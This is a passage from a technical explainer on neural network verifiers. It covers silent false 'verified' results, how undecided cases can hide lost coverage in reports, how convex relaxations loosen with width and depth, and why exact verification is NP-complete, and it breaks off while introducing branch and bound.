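# Coverage and silent failure of neural network verifiers as models grow

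## What a verifier claims and how its answer can mislead

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a stated region. The usual alternative is testing, in which an engineer runs the network on a finite list of inputs and checks the outputs. Even a small region holds too many inputs to list, so a network can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. A verifier uses the network's weights to reason about the whole region at once. Engineers want these proofs for safety-critical tasks such as advising unmanned aircraft on manoeuvres or reading traffic signs. Since 2020, research groups have compared their verifiers in the yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP).

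Verifiers sometimes give no answer, and this happens more often as networks grow. They also sometimes return "verified" when a counterexample exists, or when the statement they proved is much narrower than the one the reader has in mind. Both kinds of misleading "verified" result are silent failures, because the output gives no sign of the problem.

### What the tool has to prove

A classifier network is a function $f$ that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The numbers pass through layers, each of which multiplies them by weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear step, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) states the general verification problem as showing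 that whenever $x$ lies in a set $\mathcal{X}$, the output $f(x)$ lies in a set $\mathcal{Y}$. The set $\mathcal{X}$ is called the input region, and the requirement that the output lie in $\mathcal{Y}$ is called the property.

Most research concerns a single property, local robustness. Take an image $x_0$ with correct class $y$ and let every pixel change by at most $\epsilon$. The permitted images form a box of radius $\epsilon$ around $x_0$:

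$$B(x_0,\epsilon)=\{x : |x_j-x_{0,j}|\le\epsilon \text{ for every pixel } j\}$$

The margin at an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score:

$$m(x)=f_y(x)-\max_{i\neq y} f_i(x)$$

The network is robust on the box exactly when the smallest margin anywhere in the box is positive, so one input where the margin is not positive disproves the claim. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a small example in which the function returns its input, the region runs from 0.9 to 1.1, and the property requires an output of at least 1. The input 0.99 refutes the property, even though it holds on half of the region.

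In practice, verifiers also work under a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) defines an instance as a network, a property and a timeout. The competition's files state the conditions a counterexample must meet, so its result tables print "unsat" for a verified property (no counterexample exists) and "sat" for a violated one.

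### Verdicts, soundness and completeness

A verifier bounds the smallest margin from above and below. Every input that it runs through the network gives an upper limit, since the minimum cannot exceed a value already seen. A bounding calculation over the whole box gives a lower limit. If the upper limit is zero or less, the verdict is "violated", and the tool has a counterexample. If the lower limit is above zero, the verdict is "verified". Anything else is undecided, including timeouts, crashes and networks that the tool cannot read. Liu and colleagues point out that some solvers return "violated" merely because an enlarged estimate of the outputs extends outside the permitted set, even though the true outputs may all lie inside. Such a result comes with no counterexample and should be counted as undecided.

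A verifier is sound if it never returns "verified" when a counterexample exists. It is complete if it proves every true property, given unlimited time and memory. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman et al., 2024) includes the same condition, "when given sufficient resources". This condition matters because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known method runs in manageable time in the worst case. A complete verifier with a five-minute limit can therefore leave many properties undecided.

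Incomplete methods can stop short much sooner, because they replace the network's nonlinear steps by simpler sets that contain them (a convex relaxation). A test construction from Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, shows why a sound method can fail on a true property. Reduced to its smallest form, the margin is a constant plus the difference of two ReLUs that share one input $s$:

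$$m = 0.2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(s+0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s), \qquad -1\le s\le 1$$

The ReLU with the larger argument is always at least as large as the other, so the margin never falls below 0.2 and the property holds. Bounding each ReLU separately puts one between 0 and 1.5 and the other between 0 and 1, which gives a lower bound on the margin of 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the calculation does not account for both ReLUs depending on the same $s$. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network predictions, calls this state "don't know".

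Case splitting on the sign of $s$ resolves the example. Where $s$ is negative, the second ReLU is zero and the margin is at least 0.2. Where $s$ is positive, both ReLUs pass their inputs through, $s$ cancels, and the margin is exactly 0.7. In a real network, thousands of ReLUs may switch on or off within the box, and each can double the number of cases, so the verifier runs out of time.

### An undecided case, a false proof and a true proof of too little

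Coverage is the share of relevant cases for which the verifier reaches a correct verdict. Measuring it requires test cases whose correct answers are known independently of any verifier, and these are scarce. Troxell and colleagues built 225 cases in which the property holds. The label comes from a mathematical construction in 203 of them. In the other 22, made from polynomial networks, it comes from a numerical search that found no crossing of the class boundary. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 193 of the 225 cases, or 86%. Another verifier, nnenum, proved 102, or 45%, and 77 of its misses were due to errors or unsupported networks.

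A case can be undecided because the verifier rejected the input, not only because it ran out of time on a hard problem. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested software verifiers with a limit of 900 seconds per case. More than half of the inconclusive verdicts came near that limit, but almost a third came within the first seconds because many tools rejected the input. A longer time limit would not help with those early verdicts. Undecided cases are still a visible kind of failure, since anyone who sees the full list of verdicts can count them.

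A false "verified" is much harder to detect than a false "violated". A "violated" verdict is easy to check because it comes with a counterexample, which the competition's organisers run through the network. A "verified" verdict usually comes with no comparable evidence. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 competition, where the verifier Marabou returned "verified" on all of a set of vision transformers, which are image networks of a more complicated design. No other participant could produce a counterexample, so nothing contradicted the results. It later emerged that a problem with an external solver had made them unsound.

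VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for a wrong verdict and awards 10 for a right one, but the penalty applies only if someone detects the error, so it is a weak check when only one tool returns a verdict. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists vision-transformer instances, including numbers 118 and 119, that are labelled "unsat" and have a running time for only one tool. These verdicts may well be right, but no second proof supports them.

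A correct proof can also mislead if it shows less than the reader supposes. One cause is the choice of $y$ in the margin. If $y$ is the true class, a proof shows that the network is right throughout the box. For a deployed network, nobody knows the true class, so the tool has to use the network's own prediction. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that the proof then bounds the distance to the nearest change of class, but the predicted class may be wrong from the start. An input that an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate. Their extreme example is a useless classifier that returns the same class for every input and therefore gets a certificate everywhere.

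The size and shape of the box matter just as much. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, measured the distances between images of the same digit in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. For every digit, even the closest pair was much farther apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 competition. By their count, boxes around the training images covered 0% of the test images, so verifying every training image could prove nothing about a newly written digit. They propose using regions defined by which ReLUs are on and off, and for the digit 1 they verified one that contains 959 of 1,135 test images. Boxes can also miss slight rotations, which can change many pixels by more than $\epsilon$.

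Each stage of the process has its own ways of going wrong.

| Stage | Undecided case | False "verified" | True "verified", narrower question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the property | A large region makes the proof harder | No | The box is too small, or the predicted class replaces the true one |
| Bounding | The bounds are too loose | Not if the bounds really enclose the outputs | No |
| Case splitting | Time or memory runs out | Only if the tool skips a case | No |
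| Arithmetic | The margin is too close to zero to settle | Rounding lifts a bound above zero | The proof assumes exact numbers; the running network rounds |
| Program code | The tool crashes or lacks a layer type | A fault corrupts a bound or a status | The tool drops part of the stated property |
| Reporting | Does not cause it, but can hide it | Can repeat it | Leaves out the radius, the class or the number format |

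Most research effort goes into bounding and case splitting, whose limitations reduce coverage but do not produce false verdicts as long as the mathematics is right and the program implements it correctly. Silent failures come from other sources, such as unchecked assumptions in software and rounding. Zhou and colleagues traced false verdicts in two leading tools to a shared software library that assumed a particular setting in averaging layers and gave no warning when a network used a different one. Rounding inside the verifier can make a proof false. Even a valid proof may not hold for the network as it runs, because the running network also rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) illustrates this with one theoretical network and three deployments of it, one of which predicts a different class.

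### Why a failed attack is not a proof

Many verifiers begin with an adversarial attack, a search for a counterexample that usually follows the slope of the margin downhill from random starting points. Finding a counterexample settles the case. A failed attack shows only that this search found nothing from these starting points. Attacks can lower the upper limit on the smallest margin, but a proof requires a positive lower limit, which failed attacks can't provide however many are run.

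To test how often attacks miss real counterexamples, Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points while resisting attack everywhere else. This gave 260 boxes that each held a known counterexample. They ran a gradient attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, plus AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attack methods, and found no counterexample in 206 of the boxes. The planted points lay in slivers along the class boundary. For two of the networks, the team measured the average distance from these points to the nearest correctly classified input, which was 0.00026 in boxes of radius 0.5 and 0.00073 in boxes of radius 0.2.

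These networks were built to deceive, so the figure of 206 in 260 does not measure how often attacks miss counterexamples on ordinary networks. It does show that failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. Yet according to Troxell and colleagues, the competition treats a property as true when no tool finds a counterexample and the tools either return "verified" or time out.

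### How a report can hide lost coverage

Suppose an auditor samples 1,000 inputs and runs a verifier on the box around each. It returns 600 verified, 150 violated and 250 undecided, so coverage is 75%. If the verifier is sound, the 600 are robust and the 150 are not. The violated share of the sample is then between 15%, if all the undecided boxes are robust, and 40%, if none is. Nothing in the results narrows that range.

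If a report on 1,000 cases gives only "600 proved", the other 400 could all be violations, all be undecided, or be a mix of the two. Reporting only "150 failures" is worse, because readers may count the other 850 cases as safe when the tool has proved only 600 of them.

Dropping the undecided cases and dividing by the rest gives 600 out of 750, or 80% robust. This assumes that the undecided cases resemble the decided ones, which is doubtful. Troxell and colleagues moved boxes closer to a known point on the class boundary and timed α,β-CROWN on five cases at each distance. It proved all five at a gap of 0.005, but at a gap of 0.0001 it proved one and timed out on four. The sample is tiny, but the direction is what one would expect. Undecided cases gather where the margin is thin, which is also where an auditor should most expect violations.

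Leaving out timeouts does little harm when they are few and the report gives their number. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses α,β-CROWN to check explanations of how networks work, gives robustness figures for decided cases only but prints the timeout rates beside them. In the main results, these rates are 1% on MNIST and 5% on TaxiNet, a set of runway images. Leaving out 1% of cases can shift a percentage by at most one point. In the auditor's sample, 25% of cases are left out, so the true robust share could be anywhere from 60% to 85%.

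The percentage of cases verified can overstate coverage if some cases are excluded before the verifier runs. König and colleagues note that the image benchmarks of the 2022 competition excluded every image that the network already misclassified. If a network gets one image in ten wrong and the auditor samples only from the rest, 60% verified in the sample corresponds to about 54% of all images. Readers can also easily mistake a competition score for a measure of coverage, though it is meant to rank tools. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others a proportion of that, so a tool that solves 10 cases in 100 still scores 100 if no rival solves more.

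The range of 15% to 40% also depends on the verifier being sound. If it is not, the lower end still holds, because anyone can rerun the 150 counterexamples. But the true rate could exceed 40%, because some of the 600 "verified" cases may also be violations. Correcting the upper end requires an estimate of how often the tool's "verified" answers are false.

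## How convex relaxations loosen with width and depth

A verifier uses a convex relaxation to compute a lower bound on the margin, and a relaxation that is too loose can leave a true property undecided. Complete verifiers also depend on relaxations, because they need a lower bound for each subproblem. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) identifies computing these bounds as the main bottleneck of the search. How loose the bound is depends on the kind of relaxation and on how many units it passes through.

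### Interval bounds

The cheapest relaxation keeps two numbers for every unit, its lowest and highest possible value. The calculation starts from the box, where every pixel's range has half-width $\epsilon$. A unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum $z=\sum_j w_j x_j+b$. If input $x_j$ has centre $c_j$ and half-width $r_j$, then

$$\text{centre of } z=\sum_j w_j c_j+b,\qquad \text{half-width of } z=\sum_j |w_j|\,r_j$$

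A ReLU turns the range from $l$ to $u$ into the range from $\mathrm{ReLU}(l)$ to $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$. The verifier repeats these two steps until it reaches the output.

Each step of interval arithmetic would be exact if its inputs could vary independently, but they usually can't because they all depend on the same pixels. For $s$ between −1 and 1, $s-s$ is always zero, but the computed bounds are −2 and 2. The absolute values in the half-width formula cause this looseness by preventing cancellation. Suppose the absolute weights into every unit add up to 4 and every ReLU stays on. Then a half-width of 0.01 at the input becomes 0.64 after three layers. Yet the network is linear on the box, and its true output may hardly change.

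The rest of this section uses a stripped-down version of the paired-ReLU example from the previous section, without its constant of 0.2:

$$q(s)=\mathrm{ReLU}(s+0.5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s),\qquad -1\le s\le 1$$

The true minimum of $q$ is 0, reached wherever $s$ is at most −0.5. Without the constant, the interval bound of −0.8 becomes −1.

### The triangle relaxation of a ReLU

Let $z$ be the input to a ReLU, with $l\le z\le u$ over the box, and let $y$ be its output. If $l$ is at least 0, the unit passes its input through. If $u$ is at most 0, the unit returns zero. Both cases are linear and need no relaxation. The trouble comes from unstable ReLUs, where $l<0<u$ and the graph has a kink inside the range. The smallest convex set containing that graph is a triangle with three sides:

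$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

The boundaries of the first two inequalities lie along the ReLU's graph. The third bounds the output by the straight line between the graph's end points, and causes all of the looseness. At $z=0$ the real output is 0, but the triangle allows any value up to $-ul/(u-l)$. For a range from $-r$ to $r$ this maximum is $r/2$, so doubling the range's width doubles the maximum error.

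A verifier can write down these inequalities for every unstable ReLU, add the equations for the weighted sums, and ask a linear-programming solver for the smallest margin they allow. Both ReLUs in $q$ now refer to the same $s$, which interval bounds forget. The lower bound becomes

$$q(s)\ge \max(0,\,s+0.5)-\frac{s+1}{2}$$

The right-hand side has a minimum of −0.25 at $s=-0.5$, four times closer to the true value than the interval bound. Adding back the constant 0.2 gives a bound of −0.05, so the triangle relaxation still narrowly fails to prove the property.

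Small losses of this kind add up across a wide layer. Take $P$ such pairs, each with its own independent $s_i$, and define the margin as

$$m=1+\sum_{i=1}^{P} q(s_i)$$

The true minimum is 1 for every $P$, so adding pairs brings the property no closer to failing. But the solver can set every $s_i$ to −0.5 at once, and each pair then lowers the bound by 0.25, giving $1-0.25P$. The bound is 0.25 with three pairs, which is enough to prove the property, but the proof fails with four pairs, where the bound is 0. With a hundred pairs the bound is −24.

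Troxell and colleagues built test networks from similar pairs, but averaged the pairs instead of adding them. In the simplest case, the proof therefore fails when the average loss per pair exceeds the constant. Even tools that also split cases had trouble, and the two best of five verifiers proved 36 of the 46 instances within 600 seconds.

### Linear bounds carried back to the input

Solving a linear program for each unit is slow, so most fast tools use a method in the style of CROWN, a bounding algorithm from 2018. This method bounds each unstable ReLU with only two lines. The upper line is the top side of the triangle. The lower line is $y=\alpha z$, which is a valid lower bound for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. CROWN sets $\alpha$ to 0 if $|l|\ge u$ and to 1 otherwise, because that choice leaves the smaller area between the lines.

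Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, set out the procedure, which works backwards:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output that has a positive weight by its lower line, and each output that has a negative weight by its upper line. The result is a valid lower bound, linear in the inputs to those ReLUs.
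3. Substitute the weighted sums that feed those ReLUs, which gives a linear expression in the outputs of the layer before.
4. Repeat until only the pixels remain.

The outcome is one linear function that lies below the margin everywhere in the box, and its minimum has a simple formula:

$$m(x)\ge a^\top x+c,\qquad \min_{x\in B(x_0,\epsilon)}\left(a^\top x+c\right)=a^\top x_0+c-\epsilon\sum_j|a_j|$$

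CROWN needs no solver, but its lines require $l$ and $u$ for every unit. The verifier gets these by running the same backward pass from each layer in turn, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of layers. DeepPoly, another widely used method, is mathematically identical to CROWN.

The slope of the lower line affects how tight the bound is. In $q$, the input to the first ReLU runs from −0.5 to 1.5, so CROWN's rule gives slope 1. The bound is then $s+0.5-(s+1)/2=s/2$, with a minimum of −0.5. Slope 0.75, which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, gives a tighter bound, and slope 0.5 gives the same minimum as the full triangle relaxation.

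| Relaxation | Lower bound on one pair | Number of pairs at which the proof with constant 1 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 | 1 |
| Linear bounds, CROWN's slope rule | −0.5 | 2 |
| Linear bounds, parallel lines | −0.375 | 3 |
| Triangle, or linear bounds with slope 0.5 | −0.25 | 4 |
| True minimum | 0 | never |

Adjusting the slopes can recover some lost proofs, but it cannot do better than solving the triangle relaxation exactly, because the region between the two lines contains the triangle.

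### How one layer's looseness spreads to the next

In a deep network, loose bounds can also make stable units look unstable. Suppose a ReLU in the second layer receives $q(s)+0.1$. Its real input lies between 0.1 and 0.6, so the unit is always on and needs no relaxation. But the triangle bounds on $q$ run from −0.25 to 0.75, so the verifier computes an input range of −0.15 to 0.85. It has to treat the unit as unstable and give it a triangle, whose upper side overstates the output by up to 0.11 over the real input range. That error widens the ranges in the third layer, which makes more units there look unstable and makes the triangles of the unstable units taller.

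Salman and colleagues name three causes of looseness: this layer-by-layer build-up, the loss at each unstable ReLU, and the relaxation of each layer over a box of separately computed ranges, which discards correlations between units in the same layer.

Troxell and colleagues measured two of these effects on real benchmarks, using the fraction of unstable units and the gap between the interval bound and the smallest margin found by sampling. On the last 16 cases of a benchmark of fully connected digit classifiers, the gap was at least 200,000 times the sampled margin. This ratio can also be large because the margin is tiny, so it doesn't measure looseness alone. The unstable fraction alone did not predict timeouts, and it made little difference when the margin was sensitive to only a few input directions.

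### Why attention is harder to bound

Attention layers, the building blocks of language models and vision transformers, contain steps that are harder to relax than a ReLU. The input is a list of vectors called tokens. The layer computes a score for each pair of tokens, $S_{ij}=x_i^\top M x_j$, where $M$ is a matrix of learned weights. A softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

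$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{S_{ik}}}$$

The output for token $i$ is the average of the tokens' value vectors, weighted by $A_{ij}$. The uncertain input therefore affects both factors of the score and the value vectors that the weights multiply.

A ReLU is stable, and so exactly linear, once the verifier knows the sign of its input, but a product of two uncertain numbers is linear only if one of them is constant. If each factor can move by $r$ around its centre, the tightest convex set around the product leaves an error of $r^2$ at the centre, compared with $r/2$ for a ReLU. The product's error is smaller when $r$ is small, but it quadruples when $r$ doubles, so looseness from earlier layers increases it by a larger factor.

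Softmax makes all the weights in a row depend on one another. For example, if two tokens have scores between −1 and 1 and both carry the value 1, the output is exactly 1 because the weights add up to 1. Bounding each weight separately puts it between 0.12 and 0.88, and the output between 0.24 and 1.76. A tighter relaxation has to track the sum of the weights, and long inputs have many weights in each row.

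The available tests show gaps in software support more clearly than they show this looseness. Troxell and colleagues made 35 robust instances from single attention modules, 17 with softmax and 18 with a simpler linear form. α,β-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, proved all 35. Marabou and nnenum proved none because they do not support the required operations. Each instance has only one module, and its robustness follows from a short hand-made argument, so these results provide little evidence of how the bounds behave in a full transformer with dozens of modules.

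### The convex relaxation barrier

In 2019, Salman and colleagues showed that many fast bounding methods share the same limit on how tight their bounds can be. Their framework covers every method that encloses each nonlinear layer in a convex set and then minimises the margin over the result, including CROWN, DeepPoly and similar methods. It also covers dual methods, which approach the same minimum from below by adjusting multipliers attached to the constraints. For common nonlinear layers, the team proved that the primal and dual forms have the same best possible bound. In a ReLU network, that bound comes from solving the triangle relaxation exactly, with the tightest ranges the relaxation can supply for every unit.

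The team then computed this ceiling by solving linear programs for the upper and lower limits of each hidden unit. This took around 100 million jobs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, and more than 22 years of processor time. The networks were small by current standards, ranging from one hidden layer of 500 units to nine layers of 500, and included convolutional networks of several widths and depths. They were built for MNIST and for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Some were trained in the ordinary way, some on attacked images, and some against a relaxed bound to make proofs easier.

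One normally trained MNIST network had two hidden layers of 100 units. At radius 0.03, a gradient attack found errors for 20.4% of the test images. A fast linear method failed to prove robustness for 75.9%, and solving the relaxation exactly reduced this only to 65.7%. An exact solver with a limit of one hour per image reduced it to 48.7%. At least 17% of the test images were therefore robust but could not be proved so with the relaxation, however much computing time was used. The gap was much smaller on a network trained against a relaxed bound. At radius 0.1, 14.5% of the images were not robust, and the relaxation failed to prove robustness for 17.2%.

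Another experiment compared the largest radius each method could prove with the radius at which the attack succeeded. The table gives the median shortfall on MNIST for the exact solution of the relaxed problem. A shortfall of 50% means the provable radius was half the attack's.

| MNIST network | Normal training | Trained on attacked images | Trained against a relaxed bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 100 | 46% | 33% | 21% |
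| 9 layers of 100 | 57% | 64% | 26% |
| 9 layers of 500 | 63% | 79% | — |
| Convolutional, width 1 | 53% | 38% | 31% |
| Convolutional, width 2 | 60% | 42% | 21% |
| Convolutional, width 4 | 63% | 55% | 29% |
| Convolutional, width 8 | 69% | 56% | — |

For the first two kinds of training, the shortfall grows with both width and depth. The evidence is limited because each figure is based on only ten images, despite the large amount of computation used. An attack may also miss closer counterexamples, in which case the shortfall overstates how loose the relaxation is. The pattern does not hold on CIFAR-10, where normally trained convolutional networks of widths 1, 2 and 4 had shortfalls of 39%, 52% and 33%. Larger networks are likely to have looser relaxations, but how loose they are depends on the weights.

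### Replies to the barrier

The barrier applies only to methods inside the framework, and researchers soon found methods outside it. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, still treat one ReLU at a time, but they relax it together with the weighted sum that feeds it. Their relaxation uses the separate inputs and the range of each, while the triangle uses only the total $z$.

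Take $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ with both inputs between 0 and 1. Since $x_1+x_2-1$ ranges from −1 to 1, the triangle relaxation gives $y\le(x_1+x_2)/2$. At $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$, this allows an output of 0.5, although the real output is 0. The tighter relaxation gives $y\le x_1$ and $y\le x_2$, which is exact at that point. Its advantage over the triangle can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, but a unit with many inputs may need exponentially many inequalities. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues therefore add only the inequality most violated at the current solution, which they find in time proportional to the number of inputs.

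A verifier still has to solve the larger problem, and general-purpose solvers scale badly with network size. De Palma and colleagues wrote dual solvers for this relaxation that run on graphics processors. One begins with the ordinary triangle constraints and adds a small set of the tighter ones as it runs. The other uses memory proportional to the size of the network. Both can stop at any time with a valid bound, since every setting of the dual variables gives one. De Palma and colleagues report better bounds than off-the-shelf solvers in a tenth of the time or less. Faster solvers make the tighter relaxation practical inside a case-splitting search, but they do not improve the best bound the relaxation can give.

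Multi-neuron relaxations enclose several ReLUs of a layer in one convex set. In the paired example, if $s$ is a single input, relaxing the inputs to each ReLU more carefully doesn't help, because the triangle is already the tightest convex set for one ReLU of one variable. Enclosing both ReLUs in one set gives the exact minimum of 0, because a linear quantity has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull.

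Tjandraatmadja and colleagues compared these approaches on the first 1,000 MNIST test images, excluding any that the network misclassified. Two of their networks differ in depth but share a layer width of 200 and a radius of 0.015. In the table, FastC2V and OptC2V are the fast and full versions of the tighter relaxation, and kPoly is a multi-neuron method.

| Method | Images proved, 6 layers | Images proved, 9 layers | Average time per image, 9 layers |
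|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 292 | 259 | 6 s |
| Triangle, linear program | 344 | 307 | 2,825 s |
| FastC2V | 477 | 392 | 57 s |
| OptC2V | 601 | 528 | 3,451 s |
| kPoly | 574 | 506 | not comparable |
| No counterexample found by attack | 901 | 911 | — |

FastC2V beat the full triangle program on six of the seven networks in the study, including both of these, and took a small fraction of the time. So the barrier was real, but fast methods could get past it. On the nine-layer network, the best method proved 528 of the 911 images for which the attack had found no counterexample, which still leaves 383 undecided. Every method in the table also proved fewer images at nine layers than at six. At width 100, however, DeepPoly's count rose from 160 to 182, so added depth tends to reduce the number of images proved but does not always do so.

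### What each relaxation can never prove exactly

Experiments cannot show whether a better network design would remove the looseness, but some theorems can, depending on which networks they cover. A relaxation is exact on a network if, for every input box, it returns the true minimum and maximum output. Some theorems give one network on which a relaxation is not exact. Others prove that it is not exact on any network that computes a certain function. The second kind is much stronger, because many different networks can usually compute the same function.

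The paired example has only the weaker kind of limit. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, give a construction for step-shaped functions that can be applied to $q$:

$$q(s)=0.5-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(s+0.5)\big)$$

This agrees with the original for every $s$. Intervals put the inner ReLU between 0 and 1.5 and the outer one between 0 and 0.5, so they put $q$ between 0 and 0.5, which is its exact range. The crudest relaxation now succeeds where the triangle failed, and would for any number of pairs. Baader and colleagues prove that this works for every monotone piecewise linear function of one input.

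For the absolute value, no such rewriting exists. The obvious network is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. On the range from −1 to 1, interval arithmetic gives it an upper bound of 2, but the true maximum is 1. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) that every ReLU network for this function has some box on which the interval bounds are not exact. This happens because the function has the same output at −1 and 1. Their theorem implies that for some range strictly inside −1 to 1, the interval bounds include 1, a value the function never reaches on that range.

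This result depends on requiring exactness. Baader and colleagues recall an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any positive error, some ReLU network has interval bounds within that error of the function's minimum and maximum on every box in the region. A verifier needs only a positive lower bound, so a small error would not prevent verification when the margin is large enough. The theorem does not guarantee that such a network is of a practical size or that training will find it.

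The triangle relaxation gives the exact upper bound for the absolute value on [−1, 1] when the network computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), because the upper lines for the two ReLUs add up to 1. More generally, Baader and colleagues show that every convex piecewise-linear function of one input has a network on which the triangle relaxation is exact. They left open whether this extends to all piecewise-linear functions of one input.

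The triangle relaxation is not exact for any finite ReLU network that computes the two-input function $\max(x,y)$. For the usual network, $y+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$, the relaxation gives an upper bound of $(x+y+1)/2$ on the unit square, which reaches 1.5 although the true maximum is 1. This failure is surprising because the function is convex and nondecreasing in both inputs, so its exact range can be found by evaluating it at two corners of the box.

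Baader and colleagues describe this as a limit on all single-neuron relaxations, by which they mean relaxations that use only the total input to each ReLU. The method of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues is also called "single-neuron", but it uses the separate inputs, and Baader and colleagues class it with the multi-neuron methods. On the usual network for $\max(x,y)$, it adds the inequalities $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)\le x$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)\le 1-y$. The second inequality lowers the upper bound to exactly 1.

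Multi-neuron relaxations have a limit too, but of the weaker kind. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, consider the strongest relaxation that works layer by layer, one that encloses each whole layer in its tightest convex set. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first layer of two units:

$$u_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-1.5x_2-0.5),\qquad u_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1+1.5x_2-0.5)$$

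The rest of the network computes $|u_1-1|+|u_2-1|$. The first layer can produce the points (2, 0) and (0, 2), but when both units are positive their sum is at most 1, so the true minimum of the output is 1. Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output would be 0. Constraints on later layers cannot exclude this unreachable point, because each set of constraints connects only neighbouring layers. The lower bound is therefore at most 0, however much computation the verifier uses.

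Mao and colleagues prove that for any input region with more than one point and any number $T$, some network has a layer-by-layer lower bound at least $T$ below its true minimum, so the error can be arbitrarily large. The relaxation also remains inexact if it encloses any fixed number of consecutive layers together, or if smooth functions such as the logistic sigmoid replace the ReLUs.

Unlike the triangle's failure on $\max(x,y)$, this failure depends on which network represents the function. Mao and colleagues show that every continuous piecewise-linear function has some network on which a layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation is exact, and that a given network can be made into one by adding a polynomial number of well-chosen ReLUs. Cutting the input region into suitable convex pieces also restores exactness. Both remedies require a lot of computation, since enclosing many units at once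 already takes far more than the triangle. An auditor who receives a finished network would also have to show that the rewritten version computes the same function before a proof about it could apply to the original.

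## Case splitting, time limits and undecided results

A relaxation that fails on the whole box may succeed on parts of it, so complete verifiers split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. This search always ends for a ReLU network, because the network is linear once every unstable ReLU is fixed as on or off, and a linear program can then find its exact minimum. But $n$ unstable ReLUs produce up to $2^n$ cases.

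### Why exact verification is NP-complete

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Strictly, the result concerns deciding whether a counterexample exists, meaning an input in the region that produces an output the property forbids. A problem is NP-complete if a "yes" answer can be checked quickly given a suitable hint, and if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem whose answers can be checked this way. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

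The obvious way to show that reachability is in NP is to use the counterexample as the hint to be checked. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found a gap in that argument, because a counterexample consists of real numbers and nobody had shown that these can be written with a reasonable number of digits. They instead use a list of which ReLUs are on, which turns the question into a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time. It follows that the problem can also be solved in polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs, however many inputs they have.

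To show that the problem is hard, the proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. The network has one input $x$ for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes "not" as $1-x$, and a clause with entries $v_1,v_2,v_3$ as

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-v_1-v_2-v_3)$$

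which is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The network then adds up the clauses. With $k$ clauses, the sum reaches $k$ exactly when the choice satisfies the formula.

Fractional inputs could cheat, since three entries of 1/3 also satisfy a clause. The network therefore has an extra output for each variable:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)-\tfrac12$$

This is zero only at $x=0$ and $x=1$. If the property forbids outputs where every $z$ is 0 and the sum is $k$, a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The expression for $z$ comes from Sälzer and Lange and corrects the one in the original proof, which accepted every input between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues also fixed this mistake in a later version.

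Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extends this to networks whose parameters take only two values, $c$ and $-c$. These are worst-case results, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. It could ignore many of the ReLUs, which reduced the search space by a factor of ten or more.

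### Branch and bound

Most current verifiers organise the splitting as a branch-and-bound search:

1. Bound the smallest margin over the whole box from below and above.
2. Stop if these bounds settle the verdict.
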